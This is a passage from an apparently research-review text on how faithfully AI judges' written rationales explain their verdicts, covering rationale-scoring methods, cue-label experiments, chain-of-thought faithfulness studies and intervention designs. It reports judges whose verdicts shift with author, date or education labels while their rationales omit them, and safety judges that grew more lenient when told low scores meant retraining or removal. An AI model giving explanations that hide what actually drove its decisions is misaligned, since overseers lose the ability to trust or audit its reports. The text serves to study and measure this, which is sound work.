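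(1 − a) / a.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 82% accurate on HelpSteer3 in that study, so 22% of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. For the RM-R1 judge, which was 65% accurate, the figure would be 54%. The measured rates of 26.1% and 44.2% are close enough to these estimates that guessing could explain many of the flawed critiques.

The same calculation doesn't fit the results from Lai and colleagues. Random guessing would produce a spurious correctness of about 34% for RRM-32B, but the measured rate was 59.0%, so something besides luck must have helped it pick winners. It may have used a shortcut that often coincides with quality, or detected a real fault without mentioning it. Some of its reasons may also have been valid but absent from the reference. Gemini-3-Pro's rate is far below the 28% expected from guessing, so most of its errors were probably not guesses. It may have disagreed with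 the annotators for definite reasons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also report that a wrong verdict almost always came with a flawed critique. This is partly because they measured flaws by checking whether a critique shared the main points of a human one. When the verdict is wrong, the human critique supports the other response, so the two can hardly share their main points.

Rates from different papers are not comparable, even for the same judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of flawed reasons is 26.1% in one paper and 12.4% in the other, although both used HelpSteer3. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared its critiques with the annotators' own comments, whereas Lai and colleagues compared them with a single review that Gemini-3-Pro had condensed from those comments. GPT-5's results also differ widely between two of the measures. Its Rationale Consistency is at most about 0.4, so it misses much of what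 annotators mention, yet by Lai and colleagues' measure its thinking version names the decisive factors in 88% of its correct verdicts. These results are compatible because annotators often list several minor faults alongside the main one. Differences between judges within one table are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Scoring a rationale without reference reasons

Sun and colleagues object to using reference reasons at all, because a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it but rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, treats a rationale as an argument for its verdict and gives it three scores between 0 and 1.

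For soundness, a verifier model rates whether each claim fits the evidence it cites and follows from the claims before it. If sₖ is the lowest rating among the claims about criterion k and the claims they rest on, and ωₖ is again the weight of that criterion, then

soundness = Π sₖ^ωₖ.

A criterion that the rationale never mentions gets sₖ = 1, so a judge loses no soundness by leaving things out.

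Coverage is meant to catch those omissions. The model that lists the important differences between the responses names up to six issues and gives each an importance ρ from 1 to 3. Another step matches each issue to at most one claim, again one to one, and rates the match m as 0, 0.5 or 1. With q for the validity of the matched claim,

coverage = Σ ρ m q / Σ ρ.

Decision support is the worst-case support for the verdict, the quantity from the example about following instructions and persuasiveness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a rationale with scores of 1, 1 and 0 gets 0 instead of the 0.67 that an ordinary average would give.

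In one example, a user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and arrives at about five minutes. Two sampled judgments both choose A, but only one identifies the conversion error. The other describes B's five minutes as "factually correct" and bases the choice mainly on A's presentation and its use of the standard rounded speed of light.

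| Judgment for A | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the conversion error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Calls the wrong answer correct | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

Both rationales get full marks for decision support because the reasons in each consistently support A. Someone who checked only whether the reasons favour the verdict would have accepted the bad rationale.

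Sun and colleagues tested the scores by planting faults in 2,000 judgments and counting how often each score fell by more than 0.05:

| Planted fault | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

The results justify keeping the scores separate, since each detects a fault that the others mostly miss. Omissions are the hardest to catch, and even the overall score misses about a third of them. The human readers in the study by Park and colleagues likewise noticed missing steps far less often than contradictions or inventions. The overall score also raises false alarms. It fell in 16.5% of cases when the researchers added a true point in favour of the losing response, and in 20.5% when they added true but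 irrelevant details.

DeCert doesn't need reference reasons, but it checks rationales against a list of issues generated by a model. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this. On 500 pairs with human-annotated issues, it found only 29% of the human issues, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. The larger GPT-4o reached 30% and 42%. A high coverage score therefore shows that a rationale addresses the issues GPT-4o-mini listed, which may not be the ones a person would find important.

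### What the references leave out

Human references also have gaps. For HelpSteer3, Wang, Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to keep only problems and errors. If annotators preferred a response because it was funny or unusually clear, that reason could be missing from the list unless someone had also phrased it as a fault in the other response. On this dataset, Rationale Consistency therefore mostly measures whether a judge finds the faults that annotators found.

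In one of their cases, a good reason earns no credit because the reference list omits it. A user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Response A suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized", and explains the metaphor. Response B replies that it knows of no Geoffrey Hurd and that no source supports the story about Howe either. The reference favours B. An annotator had remarked that Hurd's first name was actually Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it prepared the list. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, it criticized A for suggesting Howe and overlooking Douglas Hurd. The criticism is true and relevant, but it matched none of the three listed points. GPT-5 lost no marks because it also made all three, but a judge that relied on this reason alone would have scored 0.

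The same case suggests that a single person would not score 1 either. The reference pools comments from three annotators, one of whom objected only to the unsupported claim about "mesmerized". A judge that gave only that reason would have earned one point out of three, or 0.33, which is below the best models' average. One case can't establish how well people would score, but it is a reason not to treat 0.4 as far below human performance. A judge limited to five reasons also can't get full marks on a pair whose reference contains seven.

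Lai and colleagues had to create most of their reference rationales. HelpSteer3 comes with human comments, which Gemini-3-Pro merged into one review. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, record only which response won, so Gemini-3-Pro was told the winner and had to explain why it was better. It was told not to disagree, and to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference. These rationales were therefore written to fit a verdict, and if the label is a mistake or a matter of taste, the supposedly correct reason is made up.

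Gemini-3-Pro was both the grader and one of the judges, and it had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge on all three benchmarks. The result on PPE-Preference is the most suspicious. Gemini-3-Pro agreed with the label on only 62.7% of pairs, fewer than most of the other judges, but just 1.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious. When it chose the labelled winner, its reason nearly always matched the one it produces when given the winner. That shows self-consistency at least as much as good judgment. Its low accuracy put it behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on fidelity for that benchmark.

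But self-agreement can't explain the whole pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from other companies, also had low rates, and on HelpSteer3 the reference reasons at least started from human comments. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have several valid reasons, but argue that the right reason must usually be fairly objective because strong models agree with the references so often. This is plausible when the reason is a wrong calculation or a broken instruction. On questions of taste, the models may agree because they were trained on similar text. References from a different model, or preferably from people, would be a stronger test there.

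### How reliable are the graders?

All of these scores depend on a model that decides whether two reasons are equivalent. This is much easier with a reference. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked three models to grade 49 critiques. The models did poorly without a reference, but when they compared the core points of each critique with those of the human critique, their accuracy rose to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, 86% for GPT-5-mini and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, so the 86% figure is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

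Wang, Liu and colleagues checked MetaJudge differently, by grading the same judges with both Qwen-Plus, a relatively weak model, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger one that reasons before answering. The scores were nearly identical, with an R² of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006, so the choice between these two graders hardly affects a judge's average. But the comparison involves no people, so it can't rule out that both graders are too strict or too lenient in the same way. The researchers also inspected 93 of GPT-5's reference lists by hand and found that they reflected the annotators' comments, but this didn't test how well the graders match judges' reasoning to those lists.

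Lai and colleagues compared their grader, Gemini-3-Pro, with people on 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B. Its decisions about the rationales had an F1 score of 0.904 against human decisions. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can be high by default when most cases are positive. Gemini-3-Pro judged about 60% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on this dataset to have an acceptable rationale. If the score treats those as the positives, a grader that approved everything would already get about 0.75, so 0.904 is still good but less impressive than it sounds. Every rationale in the check came from Qwen3-14B, so the check doesn't show whether Gemini-3-Pro grades its own rationales more leniently.

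Cheaper graders agree only moderately well with Gemini-3-Pro. On HelpSteer3, F1 against Gemini-3-Pro's decisions was 0.84 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.76 for Qwen3-8B. This matters because some teams also use the graders' scores as training rewards, and a large grader would cost too much for that.

Mittal and Arike (2026) studied omissions directly in *C2-Faith*. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step, deleted some of the middle steps, and asked three models to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1, which had access to the deleted steps, supplied the reference ratings.

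| Middle steps removed | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three models overrated the damaged solutions, still giving them about 3 out of 4 when 70% of the middle steps were missing. They also ranked the solutions poorly, with rank correlations to the reference of at most 0.33. Mittal and Arike suggest that the models mistook smooth text for complete reasoning.

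The models also reported errors that weren't there. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each solution with an illogical one and asked the models whether that step followed from the ones before it. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most illogical steps, 94.7%, but it also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct ones. o4-mini caught 92.0% and rejected 10.4%. When the models had to search a whole solution for a possible error, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none.

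The figures come from older models working on mathematics, with reference ratings from another model, so they don't transfer directly to preference rationales. A grader given a list of decisive factors also has an easier job than one that must notice omissions unaided. But if graders overlook omissions in rationales too, coverage scores will be too high, and some rationales will pass without the reason that should have decided the case. An auditor can estimate how often this happens by deleting the decisive reason from a sample of good rationales and counting how many the grader still accepts.

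### "Deceptive alignment" and the cause of the verdict

Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge that is right for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training to preserve other goals, but their experiments don't test for goals or intent. When they place o3-mini in a "deceptive alignment trap", they mean that its accuracy is high and its Rationale Consistency is low. "Spurious correctness" is a better term and means nearly the same thing.

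A low score is easy to overinterpret, even without the suggestion of intent. Lai and colleagues infer from RRM-32B's results that it "frequently bases its decisions on unreliable heuristics". That may be true, but they measured the text, and a judge may have had better grounds than the ones it wrote down, as with o3-mini in the advertising example. If so, the advice to distrust its verdicts might be wrong, though its explanations would still deserve distrust.

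A high score is also poor evidence of what caused the verdict. Any human reference for the Berlin Wall example would include the sound but unfaithful reason about the correct year, so a rationale giving that reason would get a Rationale Consistency of 1 and pass the test for spurious correctness. DeCert would probably rate it highly too, since the claim is true, addresses the main issue and supports the verdict. The honest rationale, that A was longer, would fail all three checks. Judges learn from a lot of text in which people criticize answers, so they can often predict what an annotator would say about a wrong date whether or not the date influenced their verdict.

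The human reasons may not be faithful either. Annotators write their comments to explain a choice, and the annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* didn't notice when the experimenters had swapped their choices. A judge that matches such comments has learned how people justify their preferences, which may differ from what produced those preferences. Sun and colleagues say that their analyses don't establish whether a rationale reflects how the judge decided.

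## Does the text mention what moved the verdict?

A rationale can match human reasons and support its verdict but still omit the factor that decided it. To detect the omission, a researcher has to know what that factor was. The simplest way to know is to introduce the factor by attaching an irrelevant detail, called a cue, to the responses. Cues are usually labels stating who wrote a response or when it was written.

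### How a cue experiment works

The experimenter shows the judge a pair of responses, followed by a label for each, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and "Response 2 was written a long time ago (in 1950)". The judge gives a verdict and a rationale. The experimenter then swaps the labels, changing nothing else, and runs the judge again. Apart from random variation, only the labels can explain a different verdict. If the judge chose whichever response carried the 2025 label, the experimenter checks whether its rationales mention the dates.

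The design comes from research on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues put hints towards particular answers into prompts, and found that the hints changed models' answers but rarely appeared in their reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned one, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

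When applied to judges, the experiment measures the verdict shift rate, which is the share of pairs on which swapping the labels changes the verdict, and the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of rationales that mention the label. If the shift rate is high and the acknowledgment rate is low, the labels affect verdicts, but a reader of the rationales wouldn't find out.

### Labels for date, author and education

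*The Silent Judge* ran the experiment on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 pairs from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains Reddit users' answers to requests for simple explanations, and LitBench contains short stories written to the same prompt. On the ELI5 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first response 72 times when it was labeled 2025 and 42 times when it was labeled 1950. On the LitBench pairs, GPT-4o chose the first story 78 times when the labels attributed it to a human and the other to a language model, and 62 times when the labels were swapped. Gemini's figures for the same comparison were 83 and 61. None of the rationales in any condition mentioned a label, and they instead referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

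Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the results for dates, with shifts towards the response labelled 2025 in percentage points:

| Judge | ELI5 shift | ELI5 rationales naming the date | LitBench shift | LitBench rationales naming the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
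| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The most extreme case is Claude 3 Haiku on LitBench, where the date largely determined which story it preferred but its rationales never mentioned a date. Gemma and Qwen are exceptions on ELI5, where about half of their rationales mentioned the date. On LitBench, their rationales almost never did, although the date moved their verdicts nearly as much as on ELI5.

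Labels for education produced a similar pattern. On ELI5, Qwen's verdicts shifted by 51 points towards the "educated" author, and 76% of its rationales mentioned education. On LitBench, the shift was 74 points, but only 13% of rationales mentioned education. One possible reason is that a judge can naturally cite a date or a degree as grounds for trusting a factual explanation, whereas few critics would praise a story for its author's schooling.

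Gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no rationale mentioned them. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Effects* that people, like model judges, trust a text more when it is labelled as human-written than when the same text is labelled as AI-generated.

### What the two rates count

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but their tables report a net difference in how often the judge chose the first response. The two quantities can be far apart. Let T be the number of pairs on which the verdict follows the favoured label when the labels swap, and let A be the number on which it moves the opposite way, so that the judge picks the 1950 response both times. For N pairs,

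share of verdicts that flip = (T + A) / N,

net difference = (T − A) / N.

GPT-4o's 72 and 42 give a net difference of 30 points. This could mean 30 flips, all towards the newer label, or as many as 86, with 58 towards it and 28 against. The net difference is therefore only a minimum for the number of flips, but it is useful for measuring the label's overall effect because random flips go both ways and tend to cancel out. However, 100 pairs are too few to distinguish a small shift from chance. Claude 3 Haiku's net shift of 71 points is too large to be chance, but four of the six judges had a net shift of 6 points towards human authorship over a language model on ELI5, which could be chance if a few pairs also flipped the other way.

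A net difference near zero is the hardest to interpret. On ELI5, ethnicity labels produced a net shift of 0 points for Gemma and 3 for Qwen, yet 25% of Gemma's rationales and 46% of Qwen's mentioned ethnicity. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges generally don't use ethnicity as a stable cue. That may be right, but a judge that favoured Black authors on some questions and white authors on others could also have a net shift near zero.

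The problem with the acknowledgment rate is that it averages over all pairs, including those the label didn't affect, which can be the majority. In the hint experiments of *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases. A rate of zero is still informative, because if no rationale mentions the date, none of those on the flipped pairs does either. The nonzero rates don't show how often the rationales on flipped pairs mention it. Gemma produced 200 rationales for the ELI5 date test, two per pair, and 92 of them named the date. At least 37 pairs flipped, which accounts for 74 rationales. The 92 could include all of those 74 or none of them, so Gemma may have named the date every time it changed the verdict, or never.

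The prompt also made the explanations likely to omit what moved the verdict. It asked for a data object with two fields, the selected response first and "a brief explanation" second, so the judge chose a response before explaining why. It also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, and citing the author's age would have gone against that instruction. None of the six judges was a reasoning model with a thinking trace. The results are good evidence that short explanations written after a verdict can leave out what moved it, but much weaker evidence about explanations written before the verdict or about thinking traces.

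Some of the labels are relevant. A science answer from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert's answer is more likely to be right, so a judge could reasonably use both facts. A shift in the verdict isn't necessarily a fault in those cases, but failing to mention the label still is, because the user would want to know that the judge had relied on it instead of checking the answer.

With little extra work, the experimenter could improve the experiment by reporting flips in each direction, running each prompt several times to measure random variation, and computing the acknowledgment rate only on pairs that flipped. Asking for the rationale before the verdict in half the runs would show how much of the missing acknowledgment is due to the format.

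### Rationales that change when the verdict doesn't

Counting flips misses another possible effect, in which a label changes the rationale and leaves the verdict alone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, include it in a property they call cue invariance. Let X be the fixed texts, C the cue, r the verdict, e the explanation, and φ any measurable property of the explanation, such as its wording. A judge is cue-invariant if

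P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X].

A judge is cue-invariant if, on average, neither its verdicts nor its explanations change when the cue does. This differs from being faithful. The judge in the Berlin Wall example chose the longer response but could cite the correct year as its reason. That judge might also ignore every author label, which would make it cue-invariant but still unfaithful. A judge that followed a label and said so would be faithful about the label, but it would not be cue-invariant.

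Tapwal and colleagues tested five small open-weight judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little to choose between them. Two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs a tie. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

| Condition | Labels shown |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
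| Truth | Summary 1 "language model", summary 2 "traditional system" |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise |

Adding labels clearly disturbed the verdicts, but the content of the labels doesn't explain the direction. Gemma 2 9B preferred summary 1 on 540 of the 1,000 pairs without labels, on all 1,000 with the "true" labels, on 800 with the labels swapped, and on 960 with placebo badges. The result with true labels would by itself suggest a strong bias towards language models, but a judge that followed the labels should have changed sides when they were swapped. The other four judges also kept to the same side under true and swapped labels.

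To measure changes in the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without swapped labels. They turned each explanation into a vector representing its meaning and computed

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. Average drift was between 0.75 and 0.81, and they conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons for unchanged verdicts.

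The direction of this finding is believable, but the size isn't. A drift of 0.78 implies a cosine similarity of −0.56 between the two explanations, when two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries should have a clearly positive similarity. In another of the paper's experiments, which padded one summary with redundant text, drift was only 0.14 to 0.18 for the same kind of prompt. The figures for labels may be on a different scale or contain an error.

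If the effect is real, it matters to someone reading rationales even if it is small. When a judge's stated reasons change with a label but its verdict stays the same, some of those reasons don't describe what determined the verdict. Haverals and Martin provide a clearer example, in which judges' assessments of a literary feature reversed when the author's name changed.

### Fixing the evidence before choosing

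The same paper proposes a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting supporting passages, but is not yet allowed to give a verdict. The notes are then locked. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the totals determine the ranking. Its final justification must refer to the locked notes.

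Labels had almost no effect on verdicts under this protocol. Tapwal and colleagues showed judges swapped labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 5% to 22% of the time under the protocol.

The protocol seems to resist the labels mainly because it returned a tie on 82% to 94% of pairs, with or without labels. A tie is the right answer for near-identical summaries, and the ordinary prompt never produced one even though it allowed ties. But a judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and it would be useless. The protocol needs a test on pairs where one response is better, to see whether it still finds the winner and resists the labels.

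Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that named the four criteria without locking any evidence. With "true" labels, the judge was more susceptible under this prompt than under the ordinary one. They describe the prompt as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed version asks for the verdict first and then a short explanation, so the judge had no place to write notes. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of locking evidence from the benefit of writing anything before choosing.

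Locking also comes too late to prevent bias in the choice of quotations. The judge can see the labels while it takes notes, so it can look harder for faults in the summary labelled "traditional system". Hiding the labels is a simpler defence, but it isn't possible to hide a cue that is part of the response, such as its length or tone.

### Reasoning judges

Judges that write out their reasoning before they answer might behave differently, because their traces have room for considerations that a one-sentence rationale leaves out, but there is little direct evidence. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested one such judge, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, alongside two judges without traces. The judges labeled single responses safe or unsafe, and the cue was a statement in the system prompt about the consequences of the scores. In one version,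 models with low scores would be retrained; in another, they would be permanently removed; and in a third, models with high scores would reach millions of users.

All three statements tended to make the judges more lenient. In the largest effect that Gupta and colleagues highlight, the reasoning judge called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe without a statement and 23.3% with the promise of wide deployment. The average shifts were only 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The unsafe rate fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, statement, response type and dataset in the main analysis, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. For the reasoning judge on WildGuard, one of the two datasets, it rose more often than it fell.

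Gupta and colleagues report that none of the reasoning judge's 4,560 traces acknowledged the stated consequences, and conclude that reading traces can't detect this kind of bias. They searched for a list of terms that includes "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "shut down". These are ordinary words in a discussion of whether a response about chemicals or hacking is harmful, so it would be strange if thousands of such traces contained none of them. A fault in the search, such as running it on empty text, is at least as likely as the words being absent from every trace. The paper reports no check on traces known to contain the words, and its detailed results for this judge add up to 3,460 judgments instead of 4,560. The zero should not count as established until someone repeats the search.

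Tests of general reasoning models, which answer questions instead of judging, are larger and more careful. *Lie to Me* covers 12 open-weight models. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of thinking traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though answers are also much shorter than traces, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, if judges behave similarly, an auditor who receives only the rationale will miss many cues that appear in the trace.

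The problem persists in the newest models. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. All of them followed hints to some extent. The GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of following incorrect hints and rarely mentioned the hints. The researchers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the summariser may have removed some mentions.

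Every model in that study also acknowledged hints more often when they led to a wrong answer than when they led to a right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 21 when any mention of the hint counted as acknowledgment. A model that follows a hint to the right answer can usually give a genuine argument for it. Judges can often do the same, because when both responses are decent, each has real merits to cite.

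A judge may also pick up cues from material it has retrieved. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether their reasoning traces included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. For all 15, such decisions appeared less often when the evidence came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. If a judge inferred a developer's tastes from retrieved documents, its written reasoning might similarly omit their influence.

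Gema and colleagues also use more informative rates than the judge studies do. They calculate disclosure only among answers that followed the cue, then report the share of all cued answers that followed it without disclosure:

undisclosed = share following the cue × (1 − share of those that disclose it).

They count only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, which makes it more likely that the cue produced the position it took.

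### When does a text count as mentioning a cue?

Acknowledgment rates also depend on who or what counts the acknowledgments. Suppose a judge switches to whichever response is labeled 2025. The rationales below are invented.

| Rationale | Names the label? | Says that the label counted? |
|---|---|---|
| "Response 1 is from 2025, so its facts are more current." | Yes | Yes |
| "Response 1 is newer, but I chose it for its clarity." | Yes | No |
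| "Response 1 is more up to date." | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Response 1 explains the idea more clearly." | No | No |

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much such distinctions matter. It applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from the 12 open-weight models, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% of the traces as acknowledging the hint. When a panel of three language models also judged the traces the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, accepted 69.7%.

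For hints that stated someone's opinion, the panel's figure was 97.3% and Claude's 53.9%, with a kappa of only 0.06. Many of the disputed traces resembled the second rationale in the table, which mentions a professor's suggestion and then presents the same answer as independently reached. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the 12 models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

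Both methods are valid because they answer different questions. A bare mention is enough to alert a reader that the model saw the label. But if the experiment has shown that the label changed the verdict, a rationale in which the model names the label and then denies relying on it isn't faithful, so an auditor should count mentions and faithful rationales separately.

It is unclear whether the two papers on judges and labels counted every mention of the cue or only mentions that gave it as a reason for the verdict. *The Silent Judge* defines acknowledgment as mentioning the cue as a reason for the verdict, while Marioriyad and colleagues define it as referring to the cue, and neither paper describes its counting method. This ambiguity affects Gemma's 46% and Qwen's 57% most. The zeros are probably more robust, although a rationale such as "more up to date" could be an indirect reference to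 the date.

### What silence about a cue shows

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating written reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer. It found this assumption in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought. Two replies accept that models omit cues from their written reasoning but dispute what this implies.

The first is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR argued that the hints in earlier studies were so simple that a model had no need to write about them. It gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues that took some work to use. In one clue, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and the answer to the problem is the brainteaser's solution plus 4. METR counted a trace as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed the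 main steps of working it out. Among 21,272 traces in which the clue required written reasoning, it found only three that plausibly did neither.

METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and trace, without the clue, and had it decide whether the model had used one. This detector identified 99.3% of the traces that relied on a clue and correctly judged that 96.2% of the others did not. It did almost as well on simple clues, even though the traces often didn't mention them.

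These results are reassuring about complicated reasoning, but they transfer poorly to labels on responses. A judge can prefer the response marked 2025 without writing anything down, so "2025" is like the simple clues that traces often omitted. The detector also had an advantage, because a model that reaches the right answer to a problem it can't solve probably leaves a gap in its trace where the derivation should be. A rationale for preferring one decent story to another has no such gap, since the judge can justify its choice with true remarks about pacing and imagery. A fair test would give a detector judges' rationales without the labels and see whether it could identify the verdicts that the labels had changed.

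Gema and colleagues found that models disclosed less when they had to infer a preference, which appears to conflict with METR's findings. But METR accepted a trace that showed the working, while Gema and colleagues required a stated decision to act on the preference. The inference may also have been easy, since the models they checked could identify the preference from the raw material more than 80% of the time.

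The second reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out that any short account of a large computation must omit things. In their main tests, on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. Many of these explanations still passed other tests of faithfulness, which altered the text or the model. Zaman and Srivastava report that the findings also hold for larger models and for reasoning models.

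Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many explanations per question and measured the chance that at least one of k mentioned the hint. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance reached about 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 samples but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For hints hidden in metadata or visual markers, extra samples hardly helped. They take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, but some of the rise comes from repeated sampling alone. If each explanation independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. When an explanation omits the hint, the other 15 don't make it more informative to the person reading it. Sampling is still useful in an audit, because one rationale that names a label gives the auditor something to test.

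Their last argument, the most relevant to judges, is that a hint can act through the written text without appearing in it. A judge that sees the label "expert" might look harder for that response's strengths, write them down, and choose the response because of what it wrote. The rationale would then omit the label but still include a real cause of the verdict, one that the label led to. In another judge, the label could settle the verdict directly, and the listed strengths could have no effect. Both judges would score zero for acknowledging the label. Telling them apart requires changing the written text and checking whether the verdict changes too.

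## Does the verdict depend on the text?

In cue experiments such as *The Silent Judge*, the judge writes its own rationale. With an open-weight judge, experimenters can easily replace that rationale with an edited version and have the judge generate only the verdict. Researchers have also altered models' internal states directly, and have tried to read an answer from those states before the model writes anything.

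### Dependence and completeness

A verdict depends on the text if changing the text can change the verdict while the request and responses stay the same. The text is complete if nothing else matters, so that changing the responses never changes the verdict as long as the text stays the same. If x is the request and responses, t the text and v the verdict,

dependence: P(v | x, t) ≠ P(v | x, t′) for some other text t′,

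completeness: P(v | x, t) = P(v | x′, t) for every other x′.

A verdict can depend on the judge's text even when the text leaves out something else that affects the verdict. For example, a judge might add up points and favour response A if the total is positive. The arguments in its text could count for up to 3 points either way, while the longer response gets 2 points for its length, which the text never mentions.

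| Run | Points from the text | Points from length | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: weak arguments for A, and A is longer | +1 | +2 | +3 | A |
| Text replaced with strong arguments for B | −3 | +2 | −1 | B |
| Original text kept, B padded until it is longer | +1 | −2 | −1 | B |

Replacing the text changes the verdict, so the verdict depends on the text. Padding B also changes the verdict, even though the text stays the same, so the text omits something that affects the verdict. A researcher who tried only the replacement could conclude that the rationale is faithful and miss the preference for length. Similarly, in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) keep only cases in which errors inserted into the reasoning change the outcome, but warn that a model may still use reasoning it never writes down.

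Completeness is a demanding standard for a judge that can still see both responses when it gives its verdict. A developer could enforce it by passing the rationale, without the responses, to a separate model that names the winner. The locked notes that Tapwal and colleagues tested are a step toward this design.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Suppose a judge has written, "A gives 1989, which is correct. B gives 1991, which is wrong. So A is better." An experimenter can change this in several ways before asking for the verdict:

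| Change | What the judge sees before its verdict |
|---|---|
| Cut it short | "A gives 1989, which is correct." |
| Remove it | "..." |
| Insert an error | "A gives 1989, which is wrong. B gives 1991, which is correct." |
| Replace it | A rationale for B that the judge wrote on another run |

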